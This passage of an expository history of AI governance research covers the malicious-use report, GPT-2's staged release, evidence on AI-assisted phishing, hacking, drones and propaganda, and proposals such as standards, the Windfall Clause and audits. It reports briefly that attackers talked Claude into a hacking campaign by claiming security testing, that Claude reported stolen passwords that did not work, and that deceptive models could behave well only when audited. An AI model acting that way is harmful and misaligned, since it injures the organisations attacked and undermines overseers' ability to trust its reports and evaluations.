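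In the *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), UK Research and Innovation, which distributes public research money, agreed with the recommendation. But it said its reviewers already assessed ethical issues and would deal with concerns about AI through the existing process, so applicants faced no new requirement.

The committee was surprised that the government's interim strategy for cybersecurity research mentioned the opportunities of AI but none of the risks. It asked that the final version cover both, along with research on protecting data from sabotage. The UK government replied that the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport would consider the risks when it developed the strategy. The peers got ministers to acknowledge in writing that AI could transform cyber threats, but the promise to consider the risks is weak evidence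 of influence.

The peers also wanted urgent research on how AI might distort public opinion. Ministers said they were already studying disinformation, including AI's effect on it. On 23 January 2018, several weeks before the malicious-use report came out, the government had announced a unit to counter disinformation, so the report can't have prompted that decision.

### A subcommittee in Washington

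Will Hurd, a Republican, and Robin Kelly, a Democrat, led the House of Representatives' subcommittee on information technology, which held three hearings on AI in 2018. That September, their *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018) named malicious use as one of four challenges from AI, alongside jobs, privacy and bias. It quoted the malicious-use report's forecast of how the typical attack would change, and adopted its three categories of digital, physical and political security.

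This is much better evidence that policymakers read the report than the Lords' footnote. But Hurd and Kelly introduced it as a report co-written by OpenAI, and did not mention Oxford or Cambridge in the passage. OpenAI had testified at one of the hearings, so an American co-author may have done more than either British institute to bring the report to the subcommittee's attention.

Hurd and Kelly made the forecasts sound better supported than they were. They wrote that the findings were consistent with Cylance's survey, but Brundage and colleagues had already cited that survey, so this added no new evidence. Hurd and Kelly also said that the United States had begun to see cyberattacks using AI, citing a newspaper item from November 2017. Three months after that item appeared, Brundage and colleagues wrote that they knew of no publicly documented case and that some popular accounts relied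 on circumstantial evidence.

The quotation had little effect on the recommendations. Hurd and Kelly told government agencies to review privacy laws, for example, and to make sure people could inspect the algorithms behind important decisions. They asked only that the government consider the possible harms of malicious use and prepare to reduce them. They wanted more public money for AI research, but did not attach the condition about misuse that the Lords had proposed five months earlier. They feared that China or Russia might overtake the United States in AI, which probably made them reluctant to recommend anything that could slow research.

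Hurd and Kelly were also cautious about regulation, and wanted a widely accepted way to measure the safety and security of AI products before Congress or the agencies wrote new rules. This was compatible with the malicious-use report's request that policymakers not impede research without good reason. But Hurd and Kelly justified their caution by pointing to the government's light regulation of the internet in the 1990s, so they may not have got the idea from the report.

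### OpenAI and the staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, a year after the report, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a system that continues a piece of text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a system learns from data. OpenAI released only a version with less than a tenth as many, because it feared that people would use the full version to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam and phishing.

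OpenAI called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a computer security practice that Brundage and colleagues had suggested AI researchers might adapt. Brundage, who had moved from FHI to OpenAI, helped to write the announcement with Clark and Amodei, so the report's argument and OpenAI's decision came partly from the same people. This connects the decision to the report more closely than a citation would, but it doesn't show that the report persuaded anyone who had not helped to write it.

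Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while preventing other scientists from reproducing its work. Other critics doubted, with some justification, that secrecy would delay a determined attacker for long. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, released a model the same size as OpenAI's, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

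OpenAI released two intermediate versions before publishing the full one in November. Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues (2019) reviewed the experiment in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news text from different versions. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and a version about half its size scored 6.72. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output.

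The delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been much use to criminals, and the experiment couldn't show which. The small difference in credibility suggests that holding back the final version, at least, prevented little harm. The delay may still have been useful practice for a more capable system, which was part of OpenAI's reason for trying it.

In 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, through the kind of central access that Brundage and colleagues had described. This arrangement also let the company charge customers, so OpenAI would have had a reason to adopt it even without concern about misuse.

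### Fraud and hacking

Brundage and colleagues did not offer their scenarios as definite forecasts, so they aren't proved wrong just because no cleaning robot had exploded by early 2023. Their general predictions are easier to test, especially the one that AI could automate tailored fraud.

Experiments on phishing suggest that this forecast was right but somewhat early, because attackers still needed human skill to get the best results. For *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues sent emails to 112 people. Between 30 and 44 per cent clicked on links in messages by GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, compared with 69 to 79 per cent for messages that people designed using specialist rules.

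The gap had closed by the following year. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested a system that looked up each person online and wrote the message without help. They divided 101 people into four groups:

| Who wrote the message | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic spam | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
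| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with human corrections | 56% |

The experiment had only about 25 people in each group, too few to show that AI did exactly as well as the experts. The difference between AI and generic spam is large enough that it probably isn't due to chance. But like ZeroFox's 2016 experiment, this one measured only clicks, not how much money criminals could make.

The report partly anticipated a fraud that criminals carried out with AI in early 2024. An employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the finance director and other colleagues were fakes. Brundage and colleagues had suggested that chatbots might "perhaps eventually" pose as a person in a video chat. Hong Kong police believed that the criminals had prepared the footage in advance, so the fraud probably needed less advanced technology than a chatbot able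 to hold a conversation on screen.

In November 2025 Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei now leads, reported the best-known case of automated hacking. It said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, including finding weaknesses and stealing data, while people approved a few important decisions in each campaign. Claude also reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

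This closely matches the forecast of more sophisticated automated hacking, though it came almost three years after the report's deadline. Much of the evidence comes from a company that sells the model involved, and outside security researchers complained that it had published too few technical details for them to check its claims. The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent also measures the model's share of the work, not how much more damage the attackers did than they could have with ordinary tools.

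The case also tested central access, which made the misuse easier to investigate than to prevent. Because Claude ran on Anthropic's computers, the company could study the attack and close the accounts. But the attackers had persuaded Claude that they were doing legitimate security testing, and Anthropic stopped them only after some of the intrusions had succeeded.

### Drones

In the physical domain, Brundage and colleagues worried most about small groups and individuals. They thought AI would let one person control many weapons and would guide those weapons where radio links were unavailable or jammed.

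The prediction about jamming has held up well. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone able to attack without a connection to its operator, against retreating fighters in 2020. A weapon with the predicted ability had therefore been used in a real war within the malicious-use report's five-year forecast period. The panel did not establish whether the drones had chosen their own targets on that occasion, or whether they had killed anyone.

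Later, Russia and Ukraine both developed drones that could continue towards a target after losing contact with the pilot. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 drones into Russia in lorries and used them to attack air bases, destroying or damaging long-range bombers. Ukrainian officials said that people piloted the drones and that software could take over if the signal failed. AI therefore made the attack more reliable, but people did the months of planning and smuggling.

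The attack also suggests that Brundage and colleagues were too optimistic about military bases, which they expected to be much better defended than crowded public places. Despite its large defence budget, Russia lost aircraft to small drones launched nearby.

The forecast was about what terrorists and lone attackers would do. They lack a state's engineers, factories and intelligence, so a state's success is not evidence for it. The wars could still help smaller groups, because they showed that the technology works and made it more familiar.

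### Propaganda and surveillance

Brundage and colleagues predicted "highly realistic" fake videos of political leaders. In March 2022, hackers put a fake video on a Ukrainian television channel's website in which President Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. This type of attack came within five years, as forecast, but the video was crude. Zelensky quickly denied it, and Ukrainian soldiers kept fighting.

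Better forgeries have since become easy to make, but their effect on elections is hard to detect. In *AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a study for the Alan Turing Institute, Sam Stockwell (2024) looked for AI-generated disinformation that had spread widely during elections in Europe that year. He found 16 cases in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, but no evidence that they had changed the results. This is reassuring about those elections, but a count of viral posts would miss messages that people received privately, and researchers rarely know how someone would have voted if they had not seen a forgery.

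Experiments can measure persuasion more directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to one of 19 AI models about political issues. They compared these people's opinions before and after with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. The conversations changed people's opinions. Further training made a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 per cent more so.

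Those results support the forecast that AI would make persuasion cheaper, but only partly support the malicious-use report's account of how. Brundage and colleagues had expected AI to use data about people's personality and behaviour to tailor messages to each of them. In the experiments, tailoring arguments to the individual helped much less than training a model to persuade. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, which were more often false than those of less persuasive models. A campaign might therefore not need the detailed personal profiles that Brundage and colleagues had considered a main danger.

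The researchers also had an advantage over propagandists because they paid people to take part in the conversations. Voters can leave such a conversation or never start it, so the results show what AI can do once someone is listening, but not how many voters a campaign could get to listen.

Governments had already begun to use the kind of surveillance that the malicious-use report described. In the month the report came out, Human Rights Watch described a police system in Xinjiang, in western China, that combined data from cameras, checkpoints and other sources and picked out people for officials to investigate. Some of those people were then detained. The story of the arrested protester was close to existing practice, although the system in Xinjiang seems to have relied heavily on simple rules as well as AI.

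Brundage and colleagues also predicted that attacks would become harder to trace and that forgeries would reduce trust in genuine evidence. Neither prediction included a baseline or the amount of change that would confirm it. Both are also hard to test, because investigators can't count attackers who leave no trace, and public trust in news and video could fall for many reasons unrelated to AI.

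## 2018 to 2020: proposals for AI governance and the dispute over near-term and long-term risks

The report on malicious uses of AI left most remedies as subjects for further study. Over the next two years, researchers at GovAI, CSER and several AI companies proposed specific ones, including technical standards, a contract for sharing profits, and ways for outsiders to check developers' claims. Meanwhile, scholars argued over whether policy should address the AI already in use or the far more capable systems that had always worried FHI.

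### Policy for a world with superintelligence

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) asked what governments should aim for if superintelligence were on its way this century. An earlier version, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, began with the claim that superintelligence could plausibly arrive "in the coming decades or century". The 2018 version calls it a "speculative prospect" and assumes its arrival rather than arguing for it, so a sceptic could follow the reasoning without accepting the forecast.

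People with different politics want different things from government, and the paper doesn't try to settle who is right. Suppose someone gives a certain weight, X, to economic equality today. Superintelligence would create unusual circumstances, Y, and the question is how much weight the same person should give to equality then:

new weight = f_Y(X)

If advanced AI is a reason to give economic equality more weight, however much weight someone gave it before, then egalitarians and libertarians should both give it more, though they will still disagree about how much. Bostrom and colleagues called this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical map that assigns an arrow to every point.

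Their clearest example is a guaranteed income. Paying $40,000 a year to each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 would have cost $304 trillion, several times the world's output. After about six doublings of the economy, the same payments would take only 5 per cent of it:

7.6 billion × $40,000 ÷ 5% = $6,080 trillion

Someone who opposes a basic income today because of its cost would have much less reason to oppose it then. Fairness is another reason to share, because building superintelligence would expose everyone to some risk of extinction, and people who bear part of the risk should receive part of the benefit. Their example is a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI.

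The other aims include more work on safety, political stability, leaders who understand the technology, and protection for digital minds, which might suffer without anyone noticing. Some of these aims conflict. Bostrom and colleagues thought that preventing a catastrophe might require intensive global surveillance or a single authority able to overrule everyone else, but they also warned that AI could help a small group take power and keep it. Their method shows which considerations should count for more, but not how to choose between two that conflict.

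The paper proposed almost no actions for officials to take, and Bostrom and colleagues acknowledged that concrete policies would need further work. An impact case study for REF 2021, the official assessment of British university research, still lists the paper among its underlying research. Universities write these case studies themselves and have an interest in claiming influence.

### Dafoe's research agenda

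In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) divided further work into three areas: the technical landscape (what AI might do, and how soon), politics (how companies, governments and the public will behave) and ideal governance (which institutions people would design if they could). He distinguished AI safety, which concerns how engineers build a system, from governance, which concerns ensuring that the engineers and their employers have the incentives, time and resources to build it well.

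Dafoe asked readers to imagine that, a year in the future, a leading laboratory concludes that a major effort could produce superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, possibly in cyber operations, persuasion or AI research. Nobody would know which ability would come first or how hard it would be to make the system safe. He thought researchers should work out in advance what to advise companies and governments.

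He identified four sources of catastrophe:

- Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could let leaders rule without public support.
- AI could tempt a great power to strike first, or speed up a crisis until people could no longer manage it.
- A superhuman system might be non-aligned.
- Constant competition could force everyone to give up what they value in order to keep up with their rivals.

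Only one of these dangers is about alignment, so Dafoe's list gave more departments a reason to pay attention than Bostrom's original argument had.

For timing, Dafoe used the survey of AI researchers he had conducted with Grace and others. The median respondent gave roughly a 10 per cent chance that AI would be better than people at every task within a decade, and a 25 per cent chance within two. Like Beckstead and Ord, he warned readers not to rely heavily on such forecasts. He also said he had written for people who already gave priority to extreme risks, so the agenda shouldn't count as an attempt to convince anyone else. In slides on the Future of Life Institute's website (2019), he described policy work as the "translation of long-term goals into concrete near-term policy actions". The next three proposals were attempts at this translation.

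### Using the standards bodies that already exist

Peter Cihon, also at GovAI, argued in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) that governments did not need a new institution to coordinate rules on AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) already brought experts together to write technical standards, which are specifications for a product or for how an organisation should do something. Both had started work on AI.

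Standards are voluntary, but companies often have little choice about following them. A large customer may refuse to buy from a supplier that doesn't comply, and a government may refer to a standard in its laws. Members of the World Trade Organization must generally base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Cihon pointed out that standards bodies had already spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries and written safety rules for industries such as nuclear power.

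He worried that ISO and IEEE might neglect safety in basic research, because ISO was mainly trying to make markets work better and IEEE was mainly concerned with ethics. The leading AI laboratories were also largely absent from the committees, although some of them shared his concerns. He wanted them to take part before other companies settled the rules.

This was the easiest of the proposals for a ministry to act on, because most countries already have a national body that sends experts to ISO. In December 2023 ISO and its sister organisation for electrical standards published ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should assess AI risks, assign responsibility and keep records. But a certificate shows only that a company has a system for managing risk, not that any particular model is safe. European standards bodies also missed their 2025 deadline for the detailed standards meant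 to support the EU's AI Act. Committees that work by consensus are slow, which is a serious weakness when the technology could change within Dafoe's 6 to 24 months.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed a contract based on the earlier argument that a girl in Azerbaijan who shares the risks of AI should also share its benefits. Dafoe and Flynn had also worked on the paper that made that argument. Before it had any serious prospect of extreme profits, an AI company would promise to give away part of any it later made. The money could pay for retraining people who had lost their jobs to AI, for example, or for useful community work.

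The promise would work like an income tax, with a higher rate on each additional slice of profit. The slices depend on the size of the world economy:

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of that slice the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. The thresholds would then be $268 billion, $2.68 trillion and $26.8 trillion. The company pays nothing on the first $268 billion and continues as follows:

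1% × ($2,680 billion − $268 billion) = $24.12 billion

20% × ($5,000 billion − $2,680 billion) = $464 billion

The company would owe $488.12 billion, just under 10 per cent of its profit. Because the top rate is only 50 per cent, it would always gain by earning more and so has less reason to hide income. O'Keefe and colleagues also wanted signatories to remain competitive with companies that hadn't signed. This is harder to achieve, since a rival that kept its whole profit would have an extra $488 billion a year to invest.

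They set the lowest rate partly as a test, so that companies would start paying small amounts before large ones came due. An ordinary technology business might reach the threshold for that rate, profits of 0.1 per cent of world output, without a transformative breakthrough. In 2024 that threshold was roughly $111 billion, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion.

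To show that the promise would cost a company little, O'Keefe and colleagues supposed that the company had a 1 per cent chance of reaching such profits in 2060 and would then owe the same amount every year for ever. They discounted future payments by about 10 per cent a year and arrived at an expected cost of $649 million in 2019, which they described as only 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor had given in 2015. The comparison depends heavily on the discount rate because the payments would not start for 41 years. At exactly 10 per cent the expected cost is about $980 million, more than twice the donation, so their figure implies a rate nearer 11 per cent.

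O'Keefe and colleagues also use the low expected cost to answer the legal objection that American directors must serve their company's interests. Courts judge a decision by what directors knew when they made it. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at $100 million that year, gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options that later earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Paying that much would have been absurd for a small company, but the options were reasonable when Facebook granted them. O'Keefe and colleagues thought courts would treat a promise to give away improbable profits the same way.

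O'Keefe and colleagues agreed that taxing the profits might be better overall, and allowed for a provision that would reduce a company's payments if its taxes were too high. But their plan needs only the consent of individual companies, while a large new tax needs a political majority. It could also send money to other countries, which few national taxes do. *Democratising AI* (2023) described the clause as a middle way because taxes might not be enough. Dafoe and Garfinkel co-wrote both papers, so this is not an independent endorsement.

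Their other worry was that companies would evade the clause through loopholes or clever accounting, or break their word. They suggested careful drafting and monitoring, but admitted that these probably wouldn't stop a company determined to ignore its commitments. No leading AI company appears to have signed such a clause. OpenAI, where O'Keefe went on to work, had made a similar promise in 2019, when it limited its first investors to 100 times their money and assigned anything above that to its non-profit parent. It removed the limit in its 2025 reorganisation. A company can easily make such a promise while extreme profits seem remote, but it has more reason to escape the promise as those profits become likely.

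### Ten ways to check a developer's claims

By 2020 more than 80 organisations had published principles for AI, but outsiders usually couldn't tell whether they followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) compared this with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the laws, inspectors and engineering practices behind it, not because of the manufacturer's advertising. The report's 59 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google, FHI and CSER, proposed ten mechanisms to support verifiable claims, meaning statements by AI developers that outsiders can test against evidence.

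Four of the mechanisms concern institutions. In a third-party audit, an independent body examines confidential information and reports whether the developer's claims are accurate. The malicious-use report had already recommended red teaming, and Brundage and colleagues now wanted a professional community of friendly attackers that shared its methods across companies. Developers would pay bounties to outsiders who report bias or safety problems, as software companies do for security flaws. Bounties are harder to run for AI because a developer may have no quick way to correct a biased model. Developers would also share reports of incidents in which their systems behaved unexpectedly. A neutral organisation would collect these reports and remove names, because a company that admits a failure is the only one embarrassed by it, while everyone else learns from it.

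The first software mechanism is the audit trail, a record of how people designed, trained and used a system. Investigators could use it after an accident as they use an aircraft's flight recorder. Interpretability researchers try to explain how a model reaches its answers. Brundage and colleagues warned that a clear explanation might be false and lead people to trust a model without good reason.

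The last software mechanism is machine learning that protects privacy. One method, differential privacy, adds random noise to data, and a survey shows how it works. Each person secretly tosses a coin, answers truthfully if it lands heads, and otherwise tosses again and answers "yes" or "no" according to the second toss. If p is the true share of people whose answer is yes, then:

share who say yes = ½p + ¼

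If 40 per cent say yes, the true figure is about 30 per cent. The researchers learn this without knowing whether any individual told the truth.

The other three mechanisms involve hardware. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer that protects data and programs even if an attacker gets into the rest of the machine. In one experiment, training a model inside an enclave took about 5 per cent longer and reduced its accuracy from 92.4 to 90.8 per cent. The specialised chips used for the largest models lacked enclaves, so Brundage and colleagues asked industry and universities to develop similar protection for them. They also wanted at least one laboratory to measure precisely how much computing power a project used, and asked governments to buy computing power for academics, who could not test large commercial models without it.

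That was the only recommendation aimed mainly at governments. Most of the others asked developers to try something or share more information, and the one on audits asked only for a task force to study how to conduct and fund them. People from the companies that would bear the cost had helped write the proposals, which may explain some of this caution. But Brundage and colleagues also said that voluntary checks could not replace regulation, because consumers might not demand evidence and people harmed by AI often lack the power to stop it.

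### Audits and computing power in law

Brundage and colleagues described several kinds of audit, including one by an official body with the power to punish, one by private experts, and an internal audit whose results the company publishes. By 2026 the law on the most capable models mostly relied on the weaker kinds. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to hire any. An earlier Californian bill would have required annual outside audits from 2026, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

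The European Union goes further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by simulating attacks. Under a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, signatories also promise to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. The second exception reflects the lack of established methods for auditing AI, which Brundage and colleagues had identified. In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests some models before release, but only by agreement with the companies.

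The proposal on computing power began as a modest plan to improve how developers accounted for its use. Developers counted their calculations in different ways and used different mixtures of chips, so outsiders couldn't compare their figures. Brundage and colleagues suggested that an auditor with good records might notice that a company owned far more computing power than its declared projects used, and ask how it was using the rest. They didn't want detailed reporting to be compulsory, because it would be costly and they weren't sure that a common standard was possible.

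Legislators have since given these measurements a different purpose, which is to decide which models the law covers. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, while California's law uses 10^26. Guidance from the European Commission allows a developer to estimate the total from the hardware. With invented but realistic numbers:

10,000 chips × 10^15 calculations a second × 40% average use × 2.6 million seconds (30 days) = 1.04 × 10^25

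This model is just over the European limit, but the guidance allows an error of up to 30 per cent, so the true figure could be on either side. Computing power is a convenient measure for a regulator because a developer can estimate it before training begins and without any theory of what makes AI dangerous. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because as engineers find more efficient methods, new models below the limit may be as capable as older ones above it.

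### Two camps, or several disagreements

Many scholars of AI ethics thought that concern about superintelligence was misplaced. Baum (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, who called this concern "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". These problems included biased software and invasions of privacy. Some people who worried about superintelligence replied that such problems looked minor compared with extinction. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and urged them to cooperate on the basis of their common interest in AI.

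Stephen Cave, who ran Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre, and Ó hÉigeartaigh also thought the division was a mistake. Their paper *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) argues that each side has a self-interested reason to pay attention to the other. Research, policies and partnerships that start with today's problems could have a large effect on what happens later, so people worried about superintelligence should help to shape them. People working on present harms could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans. The paper gives the two sides reasons to talk to each other, but it doesn't show how to divide a limited budget between them.

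Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the two labels themselves. Carina Prunkl was at FHI and Jess Whittlestone at the Leverhulme Centre. They found that writers used "near-term" and "long-term" for four separate choices:

- whether to study current AI or much more advanced systems
- whether to study immediate effects or those far in the future
- whether to prefer well-understood problems or speculative ones
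- whether to give priority to harms on a very large scale

How far off an AI system is and how long its effects last are both matters of degree, and one need not determine the other. A biased algorithm that courts and banks already use could entrench inequality for generations. Researchers who label risks as either near-term or long-term could easily overlook such cases.

The labels also encouraged people to answer arguments their opponents hadn't made. Etzioni had used a survey to show that experts didn't expect superintelligence soon, but Bostrom's argument didn't depend on its arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two men really disagreed about whether anyone could do useful work on the danger yet. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had also objected that it was too early for useful work when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

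Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledged that the conflict between near-term and long-term priorities was partly real. The most extreme harms are usually among the least certain, so researchers often have to choose between studying an enormous harm and a well-understood one. They recommended that researchers state their assumptions, and hoped this would draw attention to neglected areas, such as the longer-term effects of AI not much more advanced than existing systems. They placed most of their own work in that area.

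In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas focused less on whether the two sides understood each other than on whether they could act together. Stix had coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI while working on the paper, and Maas was at CSER. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people adopt a policy without agreeing on why it is right. They thought such agreements suited urgent practical problems where the underlying dispute was unlikely to end soon. Governments had adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way, despite different beliefs about where rights come from.

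Stix and Maas also used history to argue that unity matters. In 2003 Drexler, who later worked at FHI, had a bitter public argument with the chemist Richard Smalley about nanotechnology. Stix and Maas thought the quarrel caricatured a complicated field and wasted a chance to interest politicians in responsible development. Biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed on precautions for genetic engineering, and a group of scientists who opposed missile defences helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. Three examples can't establish a general rule, and the biologists and the opponents of missile defences may have succeeded because they agreed about the danger as well as the remedy.

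Stix and Maas wanted cooperation quickly because opinions about AI were still flexible. In their summary for *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), they wrote that people working on AI policy should resolve or bypass unnecessary divisions "sooner rather than later". They feared that officials would treat the field as a collection of interest groups if its members kept quarrelling.

### What happens when both sides support audits

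Compulsory audits seem ideal for such an agreement. A civil rights group might want them because hiring software discriminates, and an alignment researcher might want them because a future model could deceive its developers. Both could support a law that lets independent experts examine AI systems, and both would benefit if more people learned to examine them. This supports Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that work on present problems can help with later ones.

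The agreement weakens once someone drafts the law. New York City has required employers to commission yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, for example, the ratio is:

30% ÷ 40% = 0.75

The law covers a tool because of how it is used, regardless of how little computing power it needed, whereas California's 2025 law covers a model because of the computing power used to train it, whether or not any employer uses it. An expert in one kind of audit may know little about the other.

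Prunkl and Whittlestone's questions show what the drafters have to decide: which systems to examine, how far ahead to look, how much speculation to allow and how large a harm must be to count. Two groups that support "audits" could give opposite answers to all four. Stix and Maas's method can get a bill onto the agenda, but it can't settle these choices. If auditors are scarce, each side will want them to work on its own problem, and the groups' different reasons for supporting audits will lead them to disagree about how to spend the money.

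The New York law also shows that a policy can achieve little even when people agree on it. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports on only 18. Employers can decide for themselves whether the law applies to their software, so the missing reports don't prove that anyone broke it. But they suggest that audits need a clear scope and an active regulator, whatever people's reasons for supporting them.

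### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Part of Crawford's objection is that people who hear about extinction will care less about discrimination or surveillance. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, and then asked about their concerns.

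Participants were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the objection, because the groups were large and differed only in what they had read. However, a few headlines in a survey may affect people differently from years of news coverage, and participants could say that both problems are serious without having to choose between them.

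Ministers and legislators have limited staff and parliamentary time, and a foundation that spends a million pounds on alignment can't spend it on bias. The objection may therefore be right about institutions even though it seems wrong about the public. To test that, researchers would need to follow budgets and legislation and know what governments would otherwise have done.

The proposals of these years are fairly weak evidence that long-term risks distracted from near-term ones. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* deals with bias and privacy at length, and the Windfall Clause would help people who lose their jobs. If anything, turning concerns about AI risk into policy proposals moved attention from extinction towards the kind of problems that concerned Crawford.

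### What the translation leaves out

People worried about extinction could make the opposite complaint, that these policy proposals leave out alignment itself. Standards describe how organisations should behave, and the Windfall Clause would distribute profits only after someone had built extremely powerful AI without a disaster. Audits check a developer's claims, but no developer in 2020 could honestly claim to know how to align a superintelligence.

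Brundage and colleagues noted that narrow claims are easier to verify than general ones, but that general claims usually matter more. An auditor can measure how often a model fails a particular safety test, but has no comparable measure of whether the system is safe overall. A law that demands verifiable claims may therefore encourage companies to concentrate on whatever they can measure.

Deception would make the problem worse, because a system that hid its intentions, as Armstrong had predicted in the 2015 report, could behave well during an audit and differently afterwards. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes remarked during tests that it was probably being tested. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the model can tell it is being tested, although these remarks don't show that the model had anything to hide.

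Dafoe's agenda contains the best reply. He shared the concern behind Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, that rivals would skimp on safety. If audits let rivals confirm that nobody is doing so, they can be more careful, which gives engineers longer to solve the technical problem. Some of the mechanisms would also help solve that problem directly, especially interpretability, which might reveal a model's aims without researchers having to infer them from its behaviour. But the extra time is useful only if researchers make progress, so a government that introduced audits would still need somebody to fund alignment research.

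## 2020 to 2021: extreme risks after the pandemic

In 2020 and 2021 the Oxford and Cambridge researchers argued that Britain should change how it plans for extreme risks of every kind, including those from AI. They cited Covid-19 as a recent disaster that experts had foreseen but governments had prepared for badly. Most of their proposals since 2018 had been addressed to AI companies, but they now asked ministers to create posts, offices and budgets.

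### The lesson of Covid-19

British planners had worried about an influenza pandemic since swine flu in 2009, but they expected little harm from other new diseases. In the National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious risks, they wrote that emerging infectious diseases could kill up to 100 people. By June 2021 Covid-19 had killed more than 120,000 in Britain. Their influenza plan also did not provide for a lockdown, which became one of the government's main responses.

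Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, research affiliates at CSER, described these failures in a paper on British risk management, parts of which Ord (2021) reprinted in *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach*. They complained that governments prepare for the disaster they have just had. Countries that had suffered from SARS, another coronavirus, in the early 2000s had better plans for Covid-19. Ord added that Britain put volcanic ash on its national risk assessment only in 2012, after two Icelandic eruptions, although evidence from the 1700s had shown the danger. A government that works this way will not plan for an AI catastrophe until one has happened.

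This is a good argument for planning beyond recent experience, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous. Pandemics have killed people throughout history, and AI has no similar record. Governments also prepare for disasters that never come. In July 2009 British planners gave 65,000 deaths as their worst case for swine flu, but 457 people died. An official who remembered both pandemics could reasonably ask how to tell which warnings will prove right.

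The researchers thought they had little time to make their case. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) compared the public's new interest in preventing disasters to the immunity people have after an infection, which fades over time.

### Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*

Ord published his book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, in March 2020, as Covid-19 was spreading through Europe. It contains his estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years:

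| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Non-aligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, super-volcanoes and exploding stars together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

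If the risks are independent, the total is one minus the chance of escaping all of them:

1 − (9/10 × 29/30 × 29/30 × 49/50 × …) = about 0.18

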